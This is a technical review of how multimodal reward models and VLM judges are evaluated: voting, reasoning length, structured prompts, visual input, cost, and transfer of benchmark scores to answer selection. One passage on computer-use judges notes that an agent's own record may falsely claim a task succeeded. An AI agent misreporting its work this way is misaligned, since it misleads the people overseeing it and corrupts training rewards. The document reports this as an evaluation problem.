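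Li and colleagues report that the decoding settings had minimal impact in their validation. That result may not answer the criticism, because a setting can leave average accuracy unchanged and still remove the variation that voting depends on.

If the runs were nearly identical, most of the variation came from the random order of the answers. A pair then belongs to one of three groups: the judge is right in both orders, wrong in both, or right in only one. Voting can't change the first two groups, and on the third it is a coin flip at any odd K. The expected curve is flat. (This is an inference from the settings, since the published curves don't separate the effect of order from that of sampling.)

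Chance could then explain part of the reported changes. If the order of the responses decides the verdict on 30% of pairs, the random orders alone would typically shift macro accuracy by about one point between K = 1 and K = 5, because the general category has only 183 pairs but counts for a third of the score. Qwen2-VL-72B's loss of 1.7 points would not be unusual, but Molmo-72B's loss of 2.6 points is harder to explain this way.

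#### The case against the benchmark's pairs

The losses may also come from the benchmark's filter. Most of the pairs were selected because four small VLMs got them wrong, so p was probably below 0.5 for those models. Other judges that make the same mistakes would be in the same position as Judge Y. Qwen2-VL-72B, which is related to one of the filter models, and Molmo-72B both scored below 45% macro accuracy in the main results. GPT-4o, which was right on most pairs, gained from voting.

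This explanation fits the pattern across models well, but it needs some variation between runs, which the decoding settings mostly remove. The two explanations therefore compete to some extent, and they predict different results at a higher temperature. If the filter is the problem, raising the temperature won't make voting useful for Qwen2-VL-72B, because on the pairs it usually gets wrong, a higher temperature would make a single judgement more accurate and voting would undo that gain.

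Zhang and colleagues used different pairs and mostly different judges, so their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. Running Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B on VL-RewardBench again at temperature 1.0 would test that effect directly.

#### The case against the large gains

The gains on VideoRewardBench have a different weakness, because they are measured against a single judgement sampled at temperature 1.0, while a developer who doesn't vote would normally use greedy decoding. If sampling lowers accuracy, the first few votes only recover that loss.

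At temperature 1.0, LLaVA-Critic-72B's accuracy generally rose with more votes but was still below its greedy score at nine votes. A developer who saw only that rise could choose nine votes and get worse verdicts than one greedy run would have given. At temperature 0.5, the model passed its greedy score at nine votes. A single sampled judgement isn't always less accurate than a greedy one, however. MM-RLHF-Reward scored 54.5% with one sampled critique and 51.2% with greedy decoding.

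Part of R1-Reward's 14.3-point gain probably also comes from voting making up for missing verdicts, which may explain its greedy score of 39.0%. If 22% of its outputs lack a verdict and the rest are right half the time, nine runs will almost always include at least one usable verdict, and the score rises to 50% if ties are broken at random. The judge would then gain 11 points even though its verdicts are no better than chance. Any judge that sometimes declares a tie could benefit in the same way, to a lesser degree, because a tie in a single run can't match the label.

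As the number of votes increased to 21, R1-Reward and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, levelled off at a similar accuracy. R1-Reward therefore seems to have gained more because it started lower. Zhang and colleagues present the larger gain as a benefit of reinforcement learning, but R1-Reward is hardly an improvement if it needs many votes to catch up with the model it was trained from.

A larger model didn't necessarily gain more from voting, either. Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved by 2.0 points with five votes but apparently by only 0.9 with nine. Judge X would produce this kind of rise and fall, but on 1,563 pairs a difference of 1.1 points could easily be noise.

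Zhang and colleagues are probably right that voting had little chance of helping under VL-RewardBench's settings. But their figures overstate how much a developer would gain by voting instead of using a single greedy judgement, and they don't show that a higher temperature would have reversed the losses on that benchmark.

### R1-Reward on images

R1-Reward provides a more useful comparison, between one greedy judgement and 15 votes at temperature 1.0. The results are in per cent.

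| Test | Greedy | 15 votes | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VL-RewardBench, all pairs | 71.9 | 76.5 | 4.5 |
| General pairs | 63.8 | 66.3 | 2.5 |
| Hallucination pairs | 85.7 | 89.1 | 3.4 |
| Reasoning pairs | 64.8 | 73.7 | 8.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2 | 83.3 | 1.1 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 80.6 | 86.5 | 5.9 |

These are improvements over what the developer would otherwise use. They also show that voting can help on VL-RewardBench's pairs, at least for a judge that is right on most of them.

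Reasoning pairs gained the most on VL-RewardBench. One possible reason is that separate runs can try different calculations, so an arithmetic slip in one run needn't recur in the next, while a VLM that misreads an image is likely to misread it again. Support for this is mixed on Multimodal RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 85.8% on code but fell from 83.1% to 81.3% on maths.

Zhang and colleagues report that the curves rise fastest below five votes and then flatten. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, five votes gave 85.3% accuracy. The benchmark has only 170 pairs, and the judge got 137 right with greedy decoding, 145 with five votes and 147 with 15, so the last ten votes on every pair added two correct verdicts. The stricter Acc+ metric rose more, from 54.3% to 67.4%, but that gain is six more prompts out of 46.

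#### What "any correct" measures

A second set of curves from the same experiment shows the share of pairs for which at least one of the K judgements is correct. This share approaches 100% at K = 15, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that R1-Reward has the potential to classify every pair correctly.

The curve proves very little, because there are only two possible verdicts. A judge that flips a coin has a chance of

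1 − 0.5¹⁵ = 99.997%

of being right at least once in 15 tries. Even a judge that is right only 20% of the time would reach 96.5%. Someone also has to know the correct label to pick out the right judgement, and a developer with the label wouldn't need the judge.

A high score on this metric does show that the judge doesn't give the wrong answer every time. That helps further training with GRPO, which needs pairs with a mix of right and wrong verdicts.

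### Small gains for newer judges

Hu and colleagues repeated the voting test on Multimodal RewardBench 2, with 300 examples from each of its four tasks and up to nine votes. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained roughly 0.8 to 1.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 71.3% to 72.5%. The Qwen3-VL models did not measurably improve.

A gain of 1.2 points is about 14 of 1,200 examples. If taking nine votes changed the verdict on 120 of them, a single judge could show a net gain of that size by chance. But all four proprietary models improved, so a small benefit is likely. The gain is far below the 10.6 points reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on video. Three of the four tasks involve generated images, so the figures may not apply exactly to judging a VLM's text answers.

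Hu and colleagues note that the split between proprietary and open models resembles the one on VL-RewardBench. They varied the number of votes but not the temperature, so their test can't settle that part of the argument.

### Voting among different judges

Sampling one judge repeatedly can't correct an error that it makes most of the time, but a different judge might, if its errors fall on different examples. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on computer-use agents. Each judge reads the actions and screenshots from one run of an agent and decides whether the agent completed its task, so it labels a single run "success" or "failure" rather than comparing two runs.

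The three best judges, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each scored between 89.5% and 89.7%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have reached about 97%. The actual vote beat the best single judge by about one point, at several times the cost. The judges tend to fail on the same difficult runs, and the most common mistake for all of them is to accept an unfinished task as a success, so adding another judge that makes this mistake mostly adds another vote for the same error.

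Sun and colleagues also calculated that an ideal selector, which accepts a correct verdict from any judge in the pool, would reach 99% accuracy. This figure has the same problem as R1-Reward's "any correct" curve. A pool of two useless judges, one that always answers "success" and one that always answers "failure", would score 100%.

*BaseReward* reports a larger gain from averaging two scalar models, perhaps partly because an average accounts for how strongly each model prefers an answer, while a majority vote discards that information. Sun and colleagues suggest weighting judges by their confidence for a similar reason, but leave this for future work.

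#### Unstable labels

Repeating judgements also shows how stable the labels are. When Sun and colleagues reran a judge on the same input at temperature 0.7, 6% to 9% of its verdicts flipped. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because flips in opposite directions cancelled out. The instability therefore doesn't show up in a benchmark score, but it does affect training, where the policy receives each verdict separately. At these rates, rerunning the judge in a training run with 50,000 judgements would change 3,000 to 4,500 of the rewards.

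Voting reduces these flips slowly. Suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on 80% of examples and gives its more common verdict 70% of the time on the rest. Two single judgements would then differ on 8.4% of all examples, and two separate majority votes of five judgements each would still differ on 5.5%. With more judgements, the vote settles on the judge's more common verdict, which may be wrong.

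A developer building a dataset can discard the examples on which judges disagree. Sun and colleagues kept an agent run in their training corpus only if the votes of several strong judges were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented, which left about 85% of the runs. This filtering removes many doubtful labels, but it misses errors that all the judges share and leaves fewer difficult examples to learn from. It also can't be used when training a policy requires a reward for every answer.

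#### The price

Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest reinforcement learning run needs 51,200 judgements, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 or $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, a small judge they trained. Taking nine votes per judgement would raise these costs to about $36,000 and $612, so nine votes from the small judge would still cost much less than one from Claude. But the small judge scored 86.1%, against 89.7% for Claude, and voting will close that gap only if the small judge makes enough of its errors just occasionally when asked the same question several times.

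### A test before paying for votes

A developer can use a few hundred labelled pairs, such as those used to choose the judge, to test whether voting is worth the extra compute.

1. Run the judge once in each order with greedy decoding. This gives the accuracy that voting has to beat, and it costs two judgements per pair.
2. Sample ten judgements per pair at temperature 0.5 and another ten at 1.0, with five in each order. Count ties and missing verdicts separately from wrong ones.
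3. For each pair, calculate the share of usable verdicts that are right. Pairs between 50% and 100% will gain from voting, and pairs between 0% and 50% will lose.
4. Draw smaller groups from the ten judgements to estimate accuracy at K = 2, 4 and 6, again with equal numbers in each order. This needs no further calls to the judge.
5. Choose the temperature and K on half of the pairs, and compare the result with greedy decoding on the other half.

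If most of the improvement comes from missing verdicts, the developer should retry only those outputs, which takes much less compute than voting on every pair. If it comes from swapping the order, two greedy judgements, one in each order, may be enough, with extra votes only where they disagree.

The number of pairs limits how small a gain the test can detect. Suppose voting and greedy decoding give different verdicts on 10% of pairs. With 400 pairs in the final comparison, the gain has to be about 3.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. A gain of one point, like those on Multimodal RewardBench 2, would take nearly 4,000 pairs to confirm. A developer who can't see a gain with 400 pairs should probably spend the money on a better judge.

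If voting passes the test, the judge can stop as soon as one answer has enough votes to win, without changing the verdict. In a vote of five, the fourth and fifth judgements are unnecessary if the first three agree. For a pair that the judge gets right 80% of the time, stopping early reduces the average from five judgements to 3.6.

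## Letting the judge reason longer or see more

A developer can also use the extra compute on a single judgement. The judge can write longer reasoning before its verdict, follow a fixed sequence of checks, or receive more video frames or screenshots. Longer reasoning can help when the judge has the evidence but misinterprets it, but not when its input omits the relevant second of a video.

### Thinking before the verdict

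Many recent VLMs have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before replying. Xiong and colleagues compared judges with and without thinking on Multi-Crit, their benchmark with a separate label for each criterion. In InternVL3.5, the system prompt turns thinking on or off, so both versions have the same weights, whereas Qwen3-VL comes as two separately trained models. The researchers prompted every judge to justify its verdict, so even the versions without thinking write some reasoning first.

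The table gives the average accuracy on individual criteria in per cent.

| Model | Open-ended, no thinking | Open-ended, thinking | Reasoning, no thinking | Reasoning, thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |

Thinking helped both 8B models, especially on reasoning tasks. The larger models barely changed on open-ended answers. On reasoning tasks, one gained 2.5 points and the other lost 1.6, but these changes could easily be noise because there were only 425 reasoning labels.

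The 8B models improved partly because they less often gave the same verdict on every criterion. On the 206 open-ended prompts with conflicting criteria, InternVL3.5-8B gave those criteria different verdicts in 92 cases without thinking and 128 with it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models have less to gain because they can already apply criteria separately.

On the reasoning tasks, the 8B Qwen model with thinking nearly matches the 32B model without it. The 8B model needs roughly a quarter of the compute per token, so it uses less compute overall only if it writes fewer than about four times as many tokens (ignoring the compute used to process the input).

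A model that is better at solving problems isn't necessarily a better judge. Xiong and colleagues also tested three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using GRPO on tasks such as maths and charts. These models solved problems better than the original but were worse at recognising when two criteria favoured different answers.

#### More effort from strong judges

Sun and colleagues tested reasoning effort on the 1,019 computer-use runs in OSReward. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 77.1% to 81.7% with thinking on. But about 6% of the runs had no verdict with thinking on, and the gain was only 2.8 points on the runs that both versions judged. Qwen3.5-397B, a much stronger open model, gained 0.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.6 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.4, which is about four runs.

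Sun and colleagues conclude that thinking helps less as the judge gets stronger. This may be true, but their comparison exaggerates the effect. The Qwen models went from no thinking to thinking, while the Claude models went from a very high effort setting to the maximum, so we can't infer from Claude's small gain how much it would lose with thinking off. GPT-5.5 scored 89.0% at medium effort, 89.5% at high and 90.4% at extra-high, a total gain of 14 runs. This gain is also small, but medium effort already includes a good deal of reasoning.

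#### Switching the reasoning off after training

UnifiedReward-Think offers a more direct test because Wang and colleagues ran the trained judge in two ways, once writing out its reasoning and once giving only a verdict. The table shows VL-RewardBench scores, in per cent, for both ways and for the judge they started from.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
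| Before the reasoning training | 76.5 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| After training, direct verdict | 77.9 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 71.3 |
| After training, written reasoning | 78.1 | 72.7 | 66.0 | 72.3 |

Training raised the judge's macro accuracy by 4.7 points, and writing out its reasoning added only one more point. Overall accuracy was 73.1% with a direct verdict and 0.7 points higher with written reasoning. The macro figures are safer, because the overall figures don't agree with the category scores and the benchmark's category sizes. On generated images and videos, written reasoning added 0.6 or 0.7 points in each test.

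Wang and colleagues believe that the judge internalises its reasoning and can use it without writing it down. A simpler explanation is that the judge learned from many more preference pairs, which would help whether or not it writes out its reasoning. In both cases, a developer can train a judge to reason and then have it skip most of the written reasoning in use. The result is also a reason for caution about Qwen3-VL-8B's 13.8-point gain on Multi-Crit, because its thinking version was trained differently, which alone may account for much of the gain.

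### When the judge misreads the image

The vision encoder normally processes an image once. The judge can return to the resulting visual tokens as it writes, so longer reasoning may help it notice a detail it first overlooked. But if the encoder has lost the detail, perhaps because the text on a sign was too small, longer reasoning can't recover it. A judge that mistakes a coat on a motorcycle seat for a rider may write a longer and more convincing argument for the wrong answer.

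Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, measured how reasoning affects VLMs that answer questions rather than judge answers. They ran 14 models on 12 kinds of task, once with a direct answer and once with step-by-step reasoning. The average changes, in points, were largest on these tasks:

| Task | Change with reasoning |
|---|---:|
| Counting objects | −4.8 |
| Locating things in an image | −4.6 |
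| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Reasoning over several images | +4.9 |
| Maths | +6.1 |

Reasoning improved performance on calculation tasks but reduced it on some perception tasks. On logic and algorithm tasks, it helped the larger models but often not the smaller ones.

Jin and colleagues then divided the models' reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where a model reconsidered the image or its own argument. Models reconsidered their arguments most often around the middle, but they returned to the image less and less as the text grew. The models' attention also shifted from visual tokens to the text they had already written. When the researchers covered the crucial part of an image with a mosaic, models expressed more doubt but still rarely declined to answer.

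It isn't obvious how far this applies to judging. A model counting cars gets no hint about where it might go wrong, whereas a judge comparing the answers "four" and "five" is at least shown what is in dispute. The study also used fairly old models, including Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0.

The judging results only partly fit the pattern. On Multi-Crit, thinking helped most on reasoning tasks, as *Look Light, Think Heavy* would predict. For UnifiedReward-Think, however, written reasoning added more on hallucination pairs (2.2 points) than on reasoning pairs (0.6 points). The 0.6-point gain amounts to about two pairs, so it may well be noise, but there is no sign that reasoning made this judge worse at checking images.

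Unlike multimodal judges, text-only judges have all their evidence in text and can reread the exact words. Kumar and colleagues cite JudgeLRM, a text-only project in which supervised training helped less on tasks that needed more reasoning. In that project, judges with 3B to 7B parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to reason, surpassed GPT-4. JudgeLRM compared training methods on text, so it doesn't show that a multimodal judge would gain as much from writing more.

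### A fixed order of checks

If attention to the image fades as the text grows, it makes sense to have the judge describe the image first. MJ1's prompt does this. For the motorcycle question, a judgement might go as follows (the wording and scores are invented):

1. **Observations:** A motorcycle is standing at the roadside. Its seat is empty.
2. **Claims:** Answer A claims that someone is riding the motorcycle and that the rider is a woman. Answer B claims that nobody is riding it and that it is standing at the side of the road.
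3. **Verification:** Both claims in answer A get 0 because they conflict with the observations. Both claims in answer B get 1.
4. **Evaluation:** The judge compares the answers on criteria set for the task.
5. **Scores:** Answer A gets 2 out of 10 and answer B gets 9.

Kumar and colleagues compared this prompt with a request for open-ended reasoning, using the base model before any training. On 500 examples per task from Multimodal RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning, the latter a difference of eight or nine examples. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so even the larger gain is uncertain. Comparing the two prompts example by example might settle it.

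The test also doesn't isolate what helped. The structured prompt may have just made the judge write more, and Kumar and colleagues don't compare the fixed order with the same checks in a different order. Still, the method could plausibly work for image editing, because the judge has to compare several images. Reasoning over several images is one of the tasks where reasoning helped, and Jin and colleagues noticed that models tend to describe each image first.

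The main weakness is that step 3 compares the claims with the judge's description, which may itself be wrong. If the description wrongly includes a rider, answer A passes the check. The judge also sees both answers before it describes the photo, so a false claim could influence the description. It would be safer to get the description before showing the judge the answers, though this requires an extra call. Direct questions may also help. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues (2025) in which a model that hallucinated objects in a long caption correctly said they were absent when asked directly.

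#### One criterion at a time

A developer can also split the judgement by criterion. Multi-Crit normally uses a separate call for each criterion, or about 3.4 calls per pair. When Xiong and colleagues instead asked for all the criteria in one call, GPT-4o's average accuracy fell from 69.6% to 64.9% on open-ended answers and from 69.8% to 63.2% on reasoning. GPT-5 improved by about two points on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on open-ended answers but got worse on reasoning, while o4-mini got slightly worse on open-ended answers and 5.2 points worse on reasoning.

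When a judge assesses several criteria in a single call, it often repeats its earlier verdict on the next criterion. In one example, o4-mini correctly preferred one answer for completeness and the other for factual accuracy when asked about each separately, but it preferred the more complete answer on both criteria when asked about them together. GPT-5 seems to cope well with a single call, so separate calls would be wasteful for that model.

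#### Instructions and image tools

Warning a judge about an error isn't enough to prevent it. The prompt in OSReward includes a warning that an agent's record may contain false claims of success, but accepting unfinished tasks still accounts for two-thirds of the judges' errors. Sun and colleagues suggest making the judge explicitly verify completion, but leave this for future work.

Zooming or cropping could help more than an instruction. A crop of the motorcycle's seat gives the vision encoder a larger picture of the disputed area, which may restore detail lost the first time. Jin and colleagues recommend tools of this kind and mention OpenAI's o3, which can work with images while it reasons. In Multi-Crit, o3 and o4-mini had the highest average accuracy on reasoning, but they differ from models such as GPT-4o in many other ways, so their scores don't show that image tools make better judges.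 A fair test would give the same judge the same pairs with and without a crop tool. It should also count how often the judge crops the wrong region, since a crop of the front wheel won't show whether anyone is on the seat.

### More frames and screenshots

For video, the simplest way to provide more visual evidence is to sample more frames, but whether this helps depends on the judge. On VideoRewardBench, Zhang and colleagues found that generative judges trained to write critiques benefited most from extra frames, while MM-RLHF-Reward, the only semi-scalar model they tested, got slightly worse. The decline may be specific to that model.

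About 60% of the videos last no more than a minute, so 64 evenly spaced frames would give the judge at least one per second. In a ten-minute video, the frames would be about nine seconds apart, and a brief event could fall between them. Only 102 of the 1,482 videos are longer than five minutes, so the benchmark provides little evidence about long recordings.

Seeing more screenshots did not make judges more accurate on OSReward. Sun and colleagues gave five judges between one and 16 screenshots from the end of each run. Accuracy varied by two or three points, with no upward trend. Using the last three screenshots instead of the last five changed accuracy by less than half a point.

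The difference probably comes from the text the judge receives. A judge of computer-use agents also gets a written record of the agent's actions and thoughts, which describes much of what happened. When Sun and colleagues removed this record, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Removing only the agent's thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. In VideoRewardBench, the judge gets no such record, so its only evidence about the video is the frames and the answers.

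Relying on the record is risky because the agent wrote it, and the agent may say it saved a file when it didn't. On OSWorld, another set of computer-use tasks, judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps, and they accepted more failed runs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to five screenshots being too few to confirm a long task. But their own test with up to 16 screenshots showed no overall improvement, so adding more from the end of the run may not help. The judge may need the screenshot that shows whether the file was saved, or it may have that screenshot and still rely on the agent's account.

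### What a judgement costs

The linear head in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* generates no text, so it is a useful baseline. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, Li and colleagues got 59.9% with the head on a 32B VLM and 64.6% when the same VLM generated written judgements.

Token counts depend on the pair. Suppose the image takes up 1,000 tokens, the question 50, each answer 200 and the judge's instructions 250. The head processes each answer in a separate pass, so two answers take 2 × 1,250 = 2,500 input tokens. The judge processes both answers in each pass, so judging them in both orders takes 2 × 1,700 = 3,400 input tokens, plus the tokens it generates.

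Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. The table gives the total cost in input-token equivalents, assuming that one output token costs as much as five input tokens. In the last column, 64 video frames of 200 tokens each replace the image.

| Method | Output tokens | Cost with an image | Cost with a video |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear head | 0 | 2,500 | 26,100 |
| Judge, verdict only | 20 | 3,500 | 27,100 |
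| Judge, 300-token explanation | 600 | 6,400 | 30,000 |
| Judge, 3,000-token reasoning | 6,000 | 33,400 | 57,000 |

With an image, a short explanation makes the judge 2.6 times as expensive as the head, and long reasoning makes it 13 times as expensive. With a video, the same short explanation makes the judge only 15% more expensive than the head, because the frames make up most of the input. The delay grows faster than the price because a model generates output one token at a time but can process its input in parallel.

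The gap in compute also widens with more answers. To score eight answers to the image question, the head needs eight passes, which use 10,000 units of compute. To compare every pair in both orders, the judge needs 56 judgements, which use about 179,000 units even with short explanations.

With that extra compute, Li and colleagues' judge made about 12% fewer errors than the head (35.4% of pairs instead of 40.1%). More suitable training data might close part of this gap without any writing, because the head had learned only from altered captions and three of the benchmark's four tasks involve generated images.

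Cutting a judge's input can save more money than cutting its reasoning. During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues limited their small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, to 24,576 input tokens and 512 output tokens. At the assumed prices, the output would account for only 9% of the cost of a judgement that reached both limits. Dropping two of five screenshots could save more than removing the whole explanation, with little effect on average accuracy.

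Training improved OS-Shepherd-9B much more than thinking improved any judge in the same study. It scored 9.4 points higher on OSReward than Qwen3.5-9B, the model it was trained from, and each cost about $1.36 to judge the full set of 1,019 runs. But the training took about 96,600 labelled examples and 32 H200 GPUs, so it makes sense only for a developer who needs many verdicts. For a few thousand runs, Claude Opus 4.8 is the easier choice, since it is more accurate than OS-Shepherd-9B and judged the full set for $86.

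## Using the reward model to select answers and train a policy

Developers try to improve a reward model's judgements because they want better answers or a better policy. Accuracy on preference pairs is a proxy for those improvements, and published experiments give conflicting results on how good a proxy it is.

### Evidence that benchmark scores carry over

Li and colleagues, who built VL-RewardBench, tested six judges as selectors. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B each wrote eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, and each judge compared the answers in pairs to choose one. With GPT-4o selecting, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. The accuracy gains correlated with the judges' VL-RewardBench scores, at 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B's.

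Six judges are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% intervals run from about 0.58 to 0.99 and from about 0.40 to 0.99. Some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs also come from MMMU-Pro, so a judge that is good at the college subjects has an advantage in both tests.

Hu and colleagues tested seven judges on four tasks, with two policies per task. Each judge chose among eight answers in a knockout tournament. In all eight combinations of task and policy, the judges' Multimodal RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the quality of the answers they selected. With only seven judges, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 starts at about 0.12, but eight strong correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. Only one task, the EMMA benchmark, consists of answering questions about images. On EMMA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32%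 to 45% when GPT-5 selected its answers.

In these examples the selector is much stronger than the policy. It may solve the question itself and pick a candidate that matches its answer, in which case the developer could have used the selector's answer directly.

Results in *Can MLLMs Reason in Multimodality?* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced EMMA, illustrate this worry. On a 400-question subset covering maths, physics, chemistry and coding, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered 43.5% correctly with one attempt each. When it selected among GPT-4o's answers, accuracy never exceeded 41.25%, so a developer would have done at least as well by asking Gemini once. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from choosing among eight of its own answers (36.75%, against 36% for a single answer).

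### When more candidates stop helping

Hao and colleagues also varied the number of candidates. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Tournament" means that Flash Thinking compared answers in knockout rounds, and "vote" means taking the policy's most common answer, which needs no reward model.

| Policy | Selection | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Tournament | 36.00 | 39.25 | 41.25 | 35.25 |
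| GPT-4o | Vote | 36.00 | 37.25 | 36.25 | 38.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tournament | 36.25 | 37.25 | 40.75 | 38.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Vote | 36.25 | 37.75 | 39.25 | 39.75 |
| Flash Thinking | Tournament | 43.50 | 47.25 | 47.25 | 48.00 |
| Flash Thinking | Vote | 43.50 | 48.00 | 49.00 | 50.75 |

With 16 candidates, selection made GPT-4o slightly less accurate than it was with one answer. It got 24 fewer questions right than at N = 8, which suggests a real decline but could still be chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash got only eight fewer right. Flash Thinking kept improving, but a plain vote over its answers always beat its own selection.

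A tournament can fail this way even though more candidates make it likelier that one of them is right. Suppose a share s of the remaining answers to a question is correct, and the selector prefers a correct answer to a wrong one with probability p. If answers meet at random, one round changes the correct share by

s(1 − s)(2p − 1)

The change is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so each extra round helps on questions the selector usually judges correctly and hurts on those it usually misjudges. Adding votes among a judge's own verdicts has the same effect.

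When GPT-4o generated 16 answers per question (N = 16), at least one was correct on 74% of the questions. That figure overstates what a better selector could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses.

### Evidence that benchmark scores don't carry over

The linear heads in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* provide the main counter-evidence. To make two heads with similar scores, Li and colleagues sorted their altered captions using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They trained one head on the 15,000 edits that lowered the CLIP score most and the other on the 15,000 that lowered it least.

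On Multimodal RewardBench, the two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories other than safety/bias and short image questions. On VL-RewardBench, one head judged 72.0% of the hallucination pairs and 63.4% of the reasoning pairs correctly, while the other judged 78.4% and 56.8% correctly.

CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of all the pairs the edit came after that point, so the heads differ partly in where their training captions were edited. Another benchmark revealed the difference between the heads, so the result is a better argument against trusting a single average than against benchmarks in general.

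#### Choosing answers to questions

On MathVista and MMMU, two sets of questions with known answers, a vote over the policy's answers beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The heads beat the vote on 500 hard questions that Claude had written about photos. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the answer chosen from 16.

| Selector | Answers by Qwen3-VL-2B | Answers by Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
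| None (one greedy answer) | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Random choice | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Untrained 2B model | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| Linear head, 2B | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Linear head, 8B | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect selector | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The 8B policy often repeats the same wrong answer across most of its samples. On average, 85% of its answers to a question agree, or about 14 of 16. If those 14 are wrong, a majority vote picks the wrong answer, but a scorer can still pick a correct one if either of the other two is right. Both heads beat the vote here, by 7.2 and 10.8 points.

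The untrained 2B model, which ranked answers by the probability its next-token predictions gave them, also beat the vote, by 9.2 points. The heads' results are statistically no better than that. On these questions, training on altered captions apparently added little to what the frozen model could already do.

The order of the heads also reverses between the two columns. If those differences are real, no single ranking of the two reward models could be right for both policies.

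#### Choosing captions

A long image description has no most common answer to vote for, so a reward model ought to be more useful there. Li and colleagues measured the results with CHAIR, which checks captions against COCO, a photo collection in which people have marked every instance of 80 kinds of object. A program finds the objects named in a caption and looks up whether they are in the photo. CHAIR then gives two figures:

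- CHAIRs, the share of captions that mention at least one absent object
- CHAIRi, the share of all object mentions that refer to an absent object

If a photo shows only a motorcycle and a bench, but its caption mentions a motorcycle, a bench and a dog, the whole caption counts as an error in CHAIRs, while only one of its three object mentions counts as an error in CHAIRi. Neither measure penalizes calling a red motorcycle blue, and a caption that says only "a motorcycle" gets a perfect score on both.

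Averaged over two policies and two prompt sets, CHAIRs was 37.1% for greedy captions and 39.7% for captions the 8B head chose from 16 candidates. Choosing at random gives about 39%, so the head did no better than chance. A perfect selector would have reached 7.7%.

This is surprising because, in another test, every scorer preferred a caption to a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But the two scores differed by only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of scores among the policy's real captions. When 16 captions differ in many ways, the other differences can easily outweigh one invented object.

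Li and colleagues then retrained the 2B head on the policies' own mistakes, using 3,462 pairs of answers to the same prompt that automatic checks had labelled. Of these pairs, 70% were answers to MathVista or MMMU questions and the rest were captions. Captions selected with this head scored 5.1 points lower on CHAIRs than the greedy captions.

Those training pairs came from the same candidates as the test. On one set of caption prompts held out from training, the improvement was 4.1 points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.9). This is the better estimate, although the head had still trained on other COCO captions labelled by the same measure. CHAIR also doesn't measure whether the chosen captions left out useful details.

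Meanwhile, the head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, and its accuracy on the benchmark's hallucination pairs fell from 76.9% to 68.8%. A developer who chose between the two heads by their benchmark scores would have picked the one that didn't reduce hallucination.

According to the abstract, training on a policy's own mistakes lowers scores on every reward benchmark, but the detailed results include small gains. The retrained head scored 53.9% on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, up from 53.3%. A 4B head trained first on the caption edits and then on checked answers reached 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, one point higher than the head trained only on edits.

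### What could reconcile the results

The studies with positive results compared general-purpose models of very different ability, while Li and colleagues compared small variations on one design. A benchmark can distinguish the general-purpose models well and still fail to distinguish the variations.

Suppose each point of benchmark score adds one point of usefulness, and unrelated factors shift usefulness with a standard deviation of four points. If the judges' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the correlation between benchmark score and usefulness is 0.95. If their standard deviation is only two points, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the benchmark is the same.

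The tasks also differ. A strong VLM can solve an MMMU-Pro question and then pick the candidate that matches its answer, which a linear head trained to spot altered captions can't do. Open-ended descriptions have no single correct answer to match. Benchmark pairs can also be easier to judge than a set of answers from one policy. In Hu and colleagues' image-generation tasks, but not their reasoning tasks, judges agreed with people less often when both outputs came from the same model.

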